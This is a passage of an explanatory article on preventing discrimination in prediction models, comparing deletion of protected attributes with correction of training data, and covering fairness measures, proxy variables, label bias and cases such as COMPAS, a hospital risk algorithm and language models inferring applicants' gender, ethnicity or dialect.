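# Removing a protected attribute from a model, and correcting its training data, as ways to prevent discrimination

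## What does it mean for a prediction model to discriminate?

A prediction model is a rule, learned from past cases, that uses facts about a person to estimate something not yet known about them, such as whether they will repay a loan, succeed in a job or fall ill. Banks, employers and hospitals use these estimates to decide who gets credit, an interview or extra care. Law or ethics forbids certain unequal treatment in these decisions based on traits such as race, sex and age, which are called protected attributes.

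Organisations that worry about a model discriminating can delete the protected attribute from the model's inputs, or keep it and use it to correct the past records from which the model learns. Comparing these two remedies requires defining some terms, because a model can look fair under one definition and unfair under another.

### From past records to a decision

Suppose a firm has kept records of its job applicants. Each record holds some features, such as the applicant's degree and the kind of job they wanted, and a label that records whether they were accepted. A learning algorithm uses these training examples to find a function that takes the features and gives results close to the labels. For a new applicant, the function returns a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the label would be "accepted". The firm can then accept applicants whose scores are above a chosen threshold.

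The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting are equally bad, it is one half. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) imagine a lender that loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. That lender should approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is above six in seven, or about 86%.

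The protected attribute can enter this process as a feature, through other features correlated with it, or through the labels. If past recruiters turned away capable women, the records list those women as unsuitable, and a model that predicts the records well will predict more rejections of the same sort. Comparing how the groups fared also requires knowing each person's group.

### Ten job applicants

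*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) illustrates the problem with ten invented applicants. Kamiran and Calders fitted a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model, to these ten rows, and the last column gives each applicant's score.

| No. | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Accepted? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
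| 1 | M | Native | High school | Board | Yes | 98% |
| 2 | M | Native | University | Board | Yes | 89% |
| 3 | M | Native | High school | Board | Yes | 98% |
| 4 | M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Yes | 69% |
| 5 | M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | No | 30% |
| 6 | F | Non-native | University | Education | No | 2% |
| 7 | F | Native | High school | Education | No | 40% |
| 8 | F | Native | None | Healthcare | Yes | 76% |
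| 9 | F | Non-native | University | Education | No | 2% |
| 10 | F | Native | High school | Board | Yes | 93% |

The employer accepted 4 of the 5 men and 2 of the 5 women. These shares, 80% and 40%, are the selection rates of the two groups. One can compare them by subtraction or by division:

$$\frac{4}{5}-\frac{2}{5}=0.40 \qquad\qquad \frac{2/5}{4/5}=0.5$$

Men's and women's acceptance rates differed by 40 percentage points. As a ratio, a woman's chance of acceptance was half a man's. Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination by the difference, but note that one could argue equally well for a ratio.

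Ten people are too few to prove much. If an employer accepted six of these ten by lottery, four or more of those accepted would be men about 26% of the time. Kamiran and Calders therefore use a significance test to judge whether a gap is likely to be more than chance, and the difference in rates to measure how large it is.

All three rejected women had applied for jobs in education, where no man applied. The employer accepted everyone who applied for a board job, including one woman, and in healthcare it accepted the only woman and one of the two men. So within each kind of job, women did no worse than men. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) recounts the same pattern on a large scale in admissions to Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, but women had applied to the more competitive departments, and within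 departments they did slightly better. The treatment may still have been unfair, because someone may have steered women towards the competitive departments, or the education jobs may have had needlessly harsh requirements. Explaining a gap in selection rates therefore requires evidence beyond the gap itself.

### Using a trait and producing unequal results

Applicants 1 and 10 have the same ethnicity, degree and job type, and differ only in sex. The model gave the man 98% and the woman 93%. This five-point difference is the direct effect of including sex as a feature. It doesn't change either decision at a threshold of 50%, since both applicants pass. But at that threshold the model accepts exactly the people the employer had accepted, so it reproduces the whole 40-point gap in acceptances.

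A model can use a trait with little effect on its results, and it can produce very unequal results while using the trait little or not at all. In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, which the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) describes as intentional harm. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice does unjustified and disproportionate harm to a group, whatever the intent, though the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) now reads that doctrine much more narrowly.

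### Four measures of fairness

Researchers have expressed the idea of unequal results in dozens of formulas, and four matter most here. Let $A$ be a person's group, $Y$ the label (1 if positive), $R$ the score and $\hat Y$ the model's decision (1 if favourable). Each formula must hold for any two groups $a$ and $b$.

Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)$$

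An employer that meets demographic parity accepts the same share of women as of men. The formula does not use the true label, $Y$. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) counts this as an advantage in fields like employment and credit, where past discrimination may have made the labels unreliable. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes two problems with ignoring the labels. An employer could choose men carefully and women carelessly and still meet the criterion. And where the groups' true outcomes differ, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts every outcome correctly.

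Hardt and his co-authors proposed two measures that do refer to the label. Equal opportunity looks only at people whose label is positive:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=b)$$

Among borrowers who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group. Equalized odds makes the same demand of people whose label is negative as well:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=b)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

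The lender then also approves the same share of future defaulters in each group, so that the model's mistakes don't fall disproportionately on any group.

Calibration starts from the score and asks what happened afterwards:

$$P(Y=1\mid R=r,A=a)=P(Y=1\mid R=r,A=b)\quad\text{for every score } r$$

A model is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have a positive outcome equally often, whatever their group. Many researchers also require that this rate equal the score, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 have a positive outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, a score means different things for different groups, which gives whoever uses it a reason to treat people with equal scores differently. Barocas and his co-authors add that ordinary training tends to produce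 calibrated scores, provided that a person's group can be determined from the model's inputs.

The ten applicants show how much the choice of measure matters. At the 50% threshold, the model fails demographic parity by 40 points. But it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly, because it accepts all four men and both women with a positive label and rejects the one man and three women with a negative label. How reassuring this is depends on the labels. If the employer wrongly rejected applicant 7, a model that also rejects her makes no error under either of these two measures.

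### Why the measures conflict

A model can't in general satisfy all four measures at once. The obstacle is the base rate, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive. Suppose the labels are correct and call the base rate $p$. A group's selection rate is then an average of two acceptance rates:

$$P(\hat Y=1)=p\,P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1)+(1-p)\,P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0)$$

Equalized odds requires that good candidates be accepted at the same rate in every group, and that bad candidates be too. If the share of good candidates, $p$, differs between groups, the selection rates must then differ, which violates demographic parity, unless the model accepts good and bad candidates at the same rate. Such a model doesn't help select good candidates.

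Calibration and equalized odds collide as well, and this collision became a public quarrel over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right. Here the "positive" outcome is reoffending. Let PPV be the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. Then

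$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

In the data from Broward County, Florida, $p$ was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35%, figures chosen only for illustration, this difference in $p$ would force their FPRs to differ. The formula gives an FPR of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants.

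Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general version for scores. Scores can be calibrated within each group, and have equal averages across groups among the positives and among the negatives, only if the groups have the same base rate or the model predicts perfectly. The ten applicants are an example of perfect prediction, because the model matches their labels exactly. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that one can keep calibration and equalise a single kind of error, but the result is no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions.

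### Deleting the trait or correcting the data

The four measures concern what comes out of a model. Unawareness concerns what goes in. Let $X$ be all the features except the protected attribute. A model could in principle be any function $f(X,A)$, and unawareness requires that $A$ drop out:

$$\hat Y=f(X),\qquad\text{so that } f(x,a)=f(x,b)\text{ for every } x$$

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) gives the usual definition, under which an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes. Under it, applicants 1 and 10 would have to receive the same score. But any function of $X$ satisfies this definition, including one that rejects everyone who applies for a job in education, which in the table would reject three women and no men. Some writers therefore want a stricter rule. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes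 a version called anti-classification that also forbids proxies, which are features that carry information about the protected attribute.

Deleting the protected attribute is understandably popular. It takes almost no work, and an auditor can confirm it by reading the list of inputs, without labels and without knowing anybody's race or sex. It also fits the widespread moral idea that a fair judge is blind to such things, and as Kilbertus notes, people often say that it avoids disparate treatment. Gajane and Pechenizkiy cite some studies in which a blind approach worked for specific tasks, and others that documented discrimination under race-blind policies in education, housing and credit.

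Some people favour correcting the data because they think the records themselves are biased. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau that wants to match candidates to jobs automatically and learns from past hiring, in which companies had systematically favoured white men for board positions. Removing race and sex from those records leaves every biased decision in place as a label. Kamiran and Calders instead use the protected attribute to change the labels, or the weight or number of the training examples, until the gap between the groups in the training data is gone, and then fit an ordinary model. They want to use the attribute only during training and have the finished model decide without it, partly because an organisation may be legally accountable for its decisions, and partly because they think it contradictory to use a trait to make decisions that should not depend on it.

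If that works, correction offers the even-handed treatment that makes deletion attractive and also reduces the inequality in results. Unlike deletion, it requires the organisation to collect the protected attribute and to decide that the gap in its records should be removed. For the ten applicants, that would mean treating the 40-point gap as the employer's doing, even though the records would look the same if education had just had fewer places to fill.

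## How can a model discriminate by a trait it is never shown?

If someone deleted sex from the records of the ten job applicants, the other columns would still reveal it for most of them. Guessing "woman" for everyone who applied for a job in education, and "man" for everyone else, gets eight of the ten right. Using degree and ethnicity as well leaves only applicant 10, a woman, mistaken for a man. A learning algorithm gives weight to whatever helps reproduce the labels, without trying to guess anyone's sex. If sex influenced the labels, features correlated with sex will help too.

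### Strong and weak proxies

In the simplest case, a single feature stands in for the trait. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical bank that serves four postcodes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank refuses every applicant from the mostly Black postcodes, it makes almost the same decisions as a bank that refuses Black applicants. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) reports that when Amazon's free same-day delivery turned out to be unavailable in Black neighbourhoods, the company said it had used no data on race.

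Some proxies are hard to foresee. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022) describes how Noah Deneau tried to identify devout Muslim taxi drivers in New York from anonymised data. He looked for drivers who were inactive at the daily prayer times and soon found four who seemed to fit.

Most features reveal little about a trait on their own, but together they can reveal a lot. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore. They made 4,000 variants by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women of four ethnic groups. They asked language models to guess each candidate's gender and ethnicity, and graded the guesses by F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the F1 for gender was 0.47 with none of these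 details and no better with languages alone. Adding activities raised it to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. Languages alone raised the F1 for ethnicity from 0.13 to about 0.97.

The variants for each job had identical qualifications, yet the 18 models in the study tended to rank Chinese men highest and Malay and Indian women lowest. In direct comparisons with the neutral résumé, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Tan and colleagues chose recognisable stereotypes, so this gap doesn't estimate how much discrimination occurs in real hiring. The Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested with résumés that differed only in the languages listed, for jobs that didn't require any particular language. The preference therefore doesn't seem to depend only on details that might tell an employer something useful, such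 as membership of a robotics club.

### How much of a penalty survives deletion

In a linear model one can work out exactly how much a proxy matters. Suppose a firm's past interview scores followed this rule, where $x$ is years of experience and $s$ is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A:

$$\text{score}=50+5x-10s$$

Groups A and B are the same size. Group A averages 6 years of experience and group B averages 4, and the variance of experience across both groups combined is 5. Past scores averaged 80 in group A and 60 in group B. Experience explains 10 points of this 20-point gap, and a penalty for belonging to group B explains the other 10.

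Now the firm deletes $s$ and fits a straight line to experience alone. The slope of that line is the covariance of experience and score, divided by the variance of experience:

$$\hat b=\frac{\text{Cov}(x,\;50+5x-10s)}{\text{Var}(x)}=5-10\,\frac{\text{Cov}(x,s)}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

With two equal groups, $\text{Var}(s)$ is 0.25, and $\text{Cov}(x,s)$ is 0.25 times the difference in average experience, which is $-0.5$. So the slope is $5+10\times0.5/5=6$, and the new model is $40+6x$. Each year of experience adds 6 points instead of 5, because experience partly indicates who is in group A. The predicted gap is $6\times2=12$ points, which is less than the original 20 but 2 points more than the difference in experience explains.

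Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Žliobaitė (2017) gives the general formula in *Fairness-aware machine learning* and notes that more data doesn't remove the bias. It disappears only if the penalty was zero to begin with or the trait is uncorrelated with the remaining feature.

The 2 surviving points are a fifth of the penalty, and that fraction has a simple meaning. Call the penalty $\beta$. Deletion changes the slope by $\beta\,\text{Cov}(x,s)/\text{Var}(x)$, and the groups' average experience differs by $\text{Cov}(x,s)/\text{Var}(s)$. Multiplying the two gives the part of the penalty that survives:

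$$\beta\,\frac{\text{Cov}(x,s)^2}{\text{Var}(x)\,\text{Var}(s)}=\beta R^2$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in group membership that a linear regression on experience explains. It equals $0.25/(5\times0.25)=0.2$. The same result holds with any number of features. When $s$ is missing, the regression in effect replaces it with the best linear guess of $s$ from the other features, and the average guess differs between the groups by exactly $R^2$.

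Suppose the firm adds postcode, hobbies and other details until $R^2$ reaches 0.9. Then 9 of the 10 penalty points remain, and the predicted gap is 19 points, almost what it was before the deletion. This happens even if postcode and hobbies had no influence on past scores. If $R^2$ were zero, deletion would remove the whole penalty.

Some individuals' scores change a lot, which the averages don't show. A member of group B with 8 years of experience rises from 80 to 88, while a member of group A with 2 years drops from 60 to 52. The steeper slope hurts anyone with little experience, and more of those people are in group B. Žliobaitė gives a similar example about the salaries of natives and immigrants, and concludes that dropping the trait is likely to amplify discrimination. The numbers in the example don't support that conclusion. Immigrants earned 760 less than natives on average, but the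 model without ethnicity predicts a gap of about 333 and recommends more for every immigrant than they were paid. Dropping ethnicity instead worsens the treatment of people with little education.

Proxies can also reorder people within a group. Suppose the firm's model, without the trait, takes 8 points off for living in a neighbourhood where most people belong to group B. Two applicants belong to group B. The first has 6 years of experience and lives in such a neighbourhood, and the second has 5 years and lives elsewhere. The old rule put the first applicant 5 points ahead, but the new model puts the second ahead. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, treat such reversals as the mark of what they call latent discrimination. They reason that the most accurate model with access to the trait ranks people correctly within each group, so a reversal suggests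 that some feature is acting as a proxy for the trait. This argument depends on the labels being right about who is better within a group.

### Prejudice in the labels

The 10-point penalty in the example is a case of label bias, which is error in the labels that disadvantages one group. Part of that penalty reached the new model through experience. A hiring tool that Amazon built and later abandoned seems to have worked this way. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) recount in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* that Amazon trained the tool on the records of a male-dominated workforce, and it learned to penalise terms and experiences more common among women.

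Label bias can also get into a model without any proxy for the trait. The calculation above assumed that 5 points per year of experience was fair. Suppose instead that interviewers marked men and women down equally for career breaks, for no good reason. Women take more breaks, so they score lower on average. Once the model has career breaks, sex adds nothing to the prediction, so deleting sex changes nothing and the unfair weight on career breaks remains. The $R^2$ formula does not capture this unfairness because it measures only how much of a penalty on the trait itself remains after the trait is deleted.

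### When the same feature means different things

If group B received a bonus instead of a penalty, removing the trait can create a gap between the groups. Suppose past scores gave group B 10 points more than group A at the same experience, because people in group B who had fewer years on paper did the job just as well. The groups' average scores were then equal. Removing the trait lowers the slope from 5 to 4 and puts group B 8 points behind on average.

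Reid and O'Callaghan demonstrate this with simulated data in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, written for the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. They invented a pool of job applicants, about 66% of them men, whose only features were gender and experience. Suitability for the job is hard to observe, so they labelled each applicant by whether the company had hired them after an interview. About one in five had been hired. The women had less experience on average, but many were still suitable.

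A logistic regression with both features was right about 77% of the time, and women made up 27% of the people it selected. When Reid and O'Callaghan deleted gender and refitted the model, accuracy fell to 74% and women's share of those selected fell to 17%. A woman's chance of selection dropped from about 72% of a man's to about 40%. The model also correctly selected a smaller share of the women whom the company had hired.

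This happened because the first model had put a negative weight on being male, which offset men's longer experience. Without gender, the model couldn't tell a suitable woman from a less suitable man with an equally short career, so it treated them alike. Experience was a weak proxy for gender, predicting it with only 66% accuracy. A stronger proxy would have helped women by letting the model recover more of the adjustment in their favour.

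Reid and O'Callaghan designed the simulation themselves, so it shows that deleting a protected attribute can worsen discrimination, but not how often it does. They say the effect varies, and *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) found both increases and decreases in discrimination in real policy data.

### Recovering traits from text and images

The examples so far used data with columns that an analyst could inspect. Text and images have no such columns, and models can infer traits from them in ways that people would struggle to notice.

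Leininger and colleagues tested this by having several language models write German résumés for every pairing of 30 anonymised job profiles with 40 names. They then removed the names, neutralised gendered job titles, and trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the remaining words. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's. Random guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.90 on résumés from ChatGPT, 0.92 on those from Gemini and 0.75 on those from Qwen 8B, a smaller open model. The most consistent clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. The remaining words gave almost no indication of whether the name was German or Turkish.

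These figures give a rough estimate of how much of a penalty survives when the protected attribute is removed. If experience in the worked example has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in each group, its $R^2$ of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.45, so almost half of a penalty would survive.

The best-known result in medicine comes from Gichoya and colleagues (2022), who showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, note that this worked across types of scan and on patients from other institutions, even where human observers couldn't see the relevant features. Nobody has fully explained how the models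 do this. *RadDiff* (2026) compared chest X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled as coming from white or Asian patients, and concluded that the clues were largely non-biological.

Chen and colleagues then looked for similar information in 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients in one New York health system. Averaged over organs, their models recovered sex with an AUC of 0.83, age group with 0.73 and self-reported race with 0.66. The results varied widely by organ. For sex, the AUC was 0.97 in stomach tissue but 0.59 in the pancreas. Race was easiest to recover from skin, at 0.79. Much of the signal remained when the researchers trained the models on groups of cases with similar diagnoses, so differences in disease between demographic groups probably don't explain all of it. Still, an AUC of 0.66 is weak, and by the rough conversion above it would let through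 less than a tenth of a penalty.

Dialect can also reveal race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) examines how language models judge speakers of African American English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models described African Americans fairly positively when the text mentioned race, but judged speakers negatively when only the dialect implied it. The contrast was sharpest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. An auditor who tests a model only by naming a race could therefore easily miss the problem.

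Later work has found the same kind of bias in other settings. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested models on tweets with the same meaning in two dialects, and found more bias when the two versions were presented together than when they were presented separately. Explicitly naming the dialect increased the bias in their tests, unlike in Hofmann's. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found bias in housing judgements that extended to Nigerian varieties of English.

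A model may be able to infer a trait without using it in its decisions, as both Leininger's and Chen's teams stress. Testing whether it uses the trait takes a further experiment. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added a college affiliation to anonymised résumés. Some listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. Models might treat these résumés differently because of the colleges' prestige. But the researchers had used separate data to find a pattern in the models' internal activity that encoded race, and when they erased it, the bias shrank significantly. This is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring race and acting on it.

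### Deleting the proxies too

The stricter rule of anti-classification requires removing the proxies as well. In the worked example, the only proxy is experience, which is also the only thing that makes one applicant better than another, so a firm that deleted it would give everyone a score of 70. Most proxies present this problem to some degree, because they carry information about both the trait and the outcome, and removing the information about the trait also removes some of the information about the outcome.

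Finding every proxy for a trait is also hard. The online textbook *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* notes that developers can't always anticipate how a model will approximate a trait, and that several slightly predictive features may together predict it accurately. Each hobby in Tan's résumés would look harmless in a review of the inputs, and an X-ray has no race column to delete. Datta and colleagues write that with enough features, almost any trait becomes predictable from the inputs as a whole, so banning everything that predicts the trait would rule out most machine-learned models.

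### When does using a proxy count as discrimination?

If organisations can't ban every proxy, they need a way to tell objectionable uses from harmless ones. One simple test is to put the trait back into the model and check whether the weight on a suspect feature changes. In the worked example, the weight on experience falls from 6 to 5 when group membership is added back, which shows that experience was partly standing in for it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) interprets New York's rules on proxies in insurance as compatible with this kind of test.

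The test's result can depend on which feature an auditor starts with. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) considers two features that carry the same information. Ridge regression, a common way of fitting linear models, gives each feature a weight of one half when both are present and a weight of 1 when it is alone. An auditor could therefore conclude that the first is a proxy for the second, or the reverse. The test also requires data on the trait, which an organisation may have stopped collecting. Auditors sometimes infer the missing trait from other information, but Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that a poor inference can make a model look more or less biased than it is.

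Datta and colleagues look inside the model instead. They split it into an intermediate calculation, with result $X$, and the rest of the program, which takes $X$ as an input. The model uses a trait $Z$ by proxy if $X$ is strongly associated with $Z$ and also influences the final decision. They measure association by

$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 1 if $X$ and $Z$ each determine the other exactly, and 0 if they are independent. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when one swaps a person's value of $X$ for that of someone chosen at random. An auditor sets a minimum for each.

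Because the association has to run both ways, the definition doesn't count some innocent uses of postcodes as uses of race. A bank might lend only in two suburbs, one mostly white and one mostly Black. Postcode predicts race in that town, but whether someone lives in either of the two suburbs doesn't, so by this definition the bank isn't using race.

The definition also covers discrimination that comparing outcomes would miss. Suppose a bank approves only keen applicants from white postcodes, and from Black postcodes approves only people with little interest in a loan, who will probably turn it down. If half of each group is keen, the approval rates are equal and the bank satisfies demographic parity. The definition still applies, because one step of the bank's program sorts people by race and the decision depends on that step.

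The drawback is that the auditor needs the model's code. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on how a model's outputs depend on its inputs can meet four requirements that seem natural for proxy use. Their definition also doesn't settle which uses are wrong, a judgement they leave to people. They note that US law doesn't count hairstyle as a proxy for race even when the two are highly correlated, and that business necessity can excuse other proxies.

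Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxy discrimination by cause and effect. It is hard to say what changing a person's race would even mean, but one can imagine changing a proxy such as their name or neighbourhood. Let $Q$ be a feature that the trait affects and that, in our judgement, shouldn't sway the score $R$. The model is free of proxy discrimination if setting $Q$ to any value leaves the distribution of scores unchanged:

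$$P(R\mid do(Q=q))=P(R\mid do(Q=q'))\quad\text{for all } q, q'$$

The symbol $do$ means that someone sets the value from outside, instead of merely observing it. For example, suppose neighbourhood $Q$ affects credit history $X$, and so does the trait $A$. With $N$ standing for all other causes of credit history, a linear version is

$$X=\alpha A+\beta Q+N,\qquad R=\lambda_Q Q+\lambda_X X$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives neighbourhood a total weight of $\lambda_Q+\lambda_X\beta$ in the score. A lender that deletes neighbourhood sets $\lambda_Q$ to zero, which leaves $\lambda_X\beta$, the part that works through credit history. To cancel that part, the lender has to keep neighbourhood in the model with a weight of $-\lambda_X\beta$, so that the score becomes $\lambda_X(X-\beta Q)$. Deleting the proxy is enough only if it doesn't affect any of the remaining features.

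This score still depends on $A$ through $\alpha$. Kilbertus and colleagues call the view that permits this dependence "benevolent", because it allows every influence of the trait except those that pass through a designated proxy. A sceptic would object to every influence except those that pass through an acceptable variable, as choice of department may have been in the Berkeley admissions. Both views require knowing what causes what. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that this can't always be determined from data on the trait, features, outcomes and scores, because different causal structures can produce identical data.

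## What has happened when the attribute was removed?

Deleting a protected attribute can narrow a gap between groups, widen it or leave it unchanged, and theory doesn't establish which is most common in practice. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* tested deletion on four problems in which an organisation can't help everyone and uses a model to decide whom to help. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, had worked with government agencies on three of the problems and took the fourth from public data so that others could repeat the test.

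### Four public-policy problems

The researchers trained many models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. They judged fairness by whether groups had equal recall, a standard called equal opportunity. Recall is the share the model picks out of everyone who turns out to need help. When the researchers chose models for accuracy alone, recall differed between groups by 30% to 100% in all four problems.

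| Problem | Number helped | Protected attribute | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 | Race | Slightly less fair |
| Housing safety inspections, San José | 500 | Median income | No change |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 10,000 | Age relative to school grade | Somewhat fairer, less precise |
| Help for school crowdfunding appeals, United States | 1,000 | Poverty level | Somewhat fairer |

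Neither improvement closed the gap. In El Salvador, deletion also moderately reduced precision, the share of selected pupils who dropped out. In San José, the model still had house prices and census data, which probably contained much the same information as median income. Only the Kansas problem involved race, so the study is better evidence that deletion has unpredictable effects than that it does harm in any particular setting.

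Most of the other remedies were unpredictable too. The researchers tried six ways of resampling the training data. Many of these helped in El Salvador and in crowdfunding, where deletion had helped, but none produced a fair model in Kansas or San José. The researchers suspect that resampling and deletion may both lead the model to treat group membership as irrelevant. Adding a fairness constraint to the training reduced the gap slightly in three problems and made it clearly worse in El Salvador. That constraint equalises errors at a cutoff of 50%, whereas these agencies' cutoffs depend on how many people they can help. Picking the fairest of many fitted models closed the gap in crowdfunding but reduced precision by nearly half.

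Using a separate threshold for each group was the only approach that worked consistently. An agency with 100 places might take the 75 highest-scoring people from one group and the 25 highest-scoring from the other, with the split chosen to equalise recall. This removed the recall gap entirely in most cases and barely reduced precision. The researchers think precision fell so little partly because, when far more people need help than can get it, many different selections are about equally good. But using separate thresholds means taking group membership into account in each decision, which removing the attribute is supposed to prevent.

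All these results treat the labels as correct. In Kansas the label was whether someone was booked into jail within a year, which depends on what the police do as well as what the person does.

### An algorithm that never used race

A wrong label can do much more damage than a proxy. American hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs get extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one that did not use race as an input, but they didn't name it. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers declined to comment on the results.

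The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia than white patients with the same score.

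To measure the effect on access to the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost \$5,147 and white patients \$4,995. But Black patients cost \$1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, transport, distrust of the health system and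 doctors' prejudices.

Putting race back into this model would have done little to correct the disparity. At the same score, Black patients had 26% more illness than white patients but cost only 3% or 4% more, so including race would have raised their predicted costs by roughly 3% or 4%. Doctors didn't correct much of the disparity either. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

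Changing the label made a large difference. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, all without race, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each rated most at risk. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The third model's group accounted for less of all spending than the first's (12.1% against 16.5%) but more of the chronic conditions (14.8% against 10.5%).

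The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Using a label that combined health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758, with race still excluded. The manufacturer chose a label closer to what it wanted to know. This differs from relabelling in Kamiran and Calders' sense, which changes recorded outcomes to close a gap.

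Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Fairway*, also blamed the labels when removing the protected attribute didn't work. They removed sex, race or age from five public datasets on income, reoffending, credit and heart disease, and found almost no change in two measures of unequal error rates. They checked the features for correlations and decided that these weren't the cause. They concluded that past prejudice had produced improper labels, but this explanation fits some of the data badly.

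The finding that deleting the attribute changed little is more convincing than the explanation for it. In the income dataset, the label is whether someone earned more than \$50,000, which is a fact rather than a judgement, and one feature records whether a person is a husband or a wife.

### Lending with and without race

Lenders have long left race out of their models, but more powerful models might reconstruct it. In *Predictably Unequal* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues predicted defaults on American mortgages with both traditional statistics and machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning.

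There are two possible reasons. The new model may infer borrowers' race from other features, which the researchers call triangulation. Or it may be more flexible, and so detect patterns that a simpler model smooths over, such as a sharp rise in defaults below a certain credit score. If more borrowers from one group fall below that score, the group's predicted risk rises even if the model has learned nothing about race. Adding race to the simpler model can distinguish the two explanations. If triangulation were the main advantage of machine learning, the simpler model should then predict almost as well as the new one.

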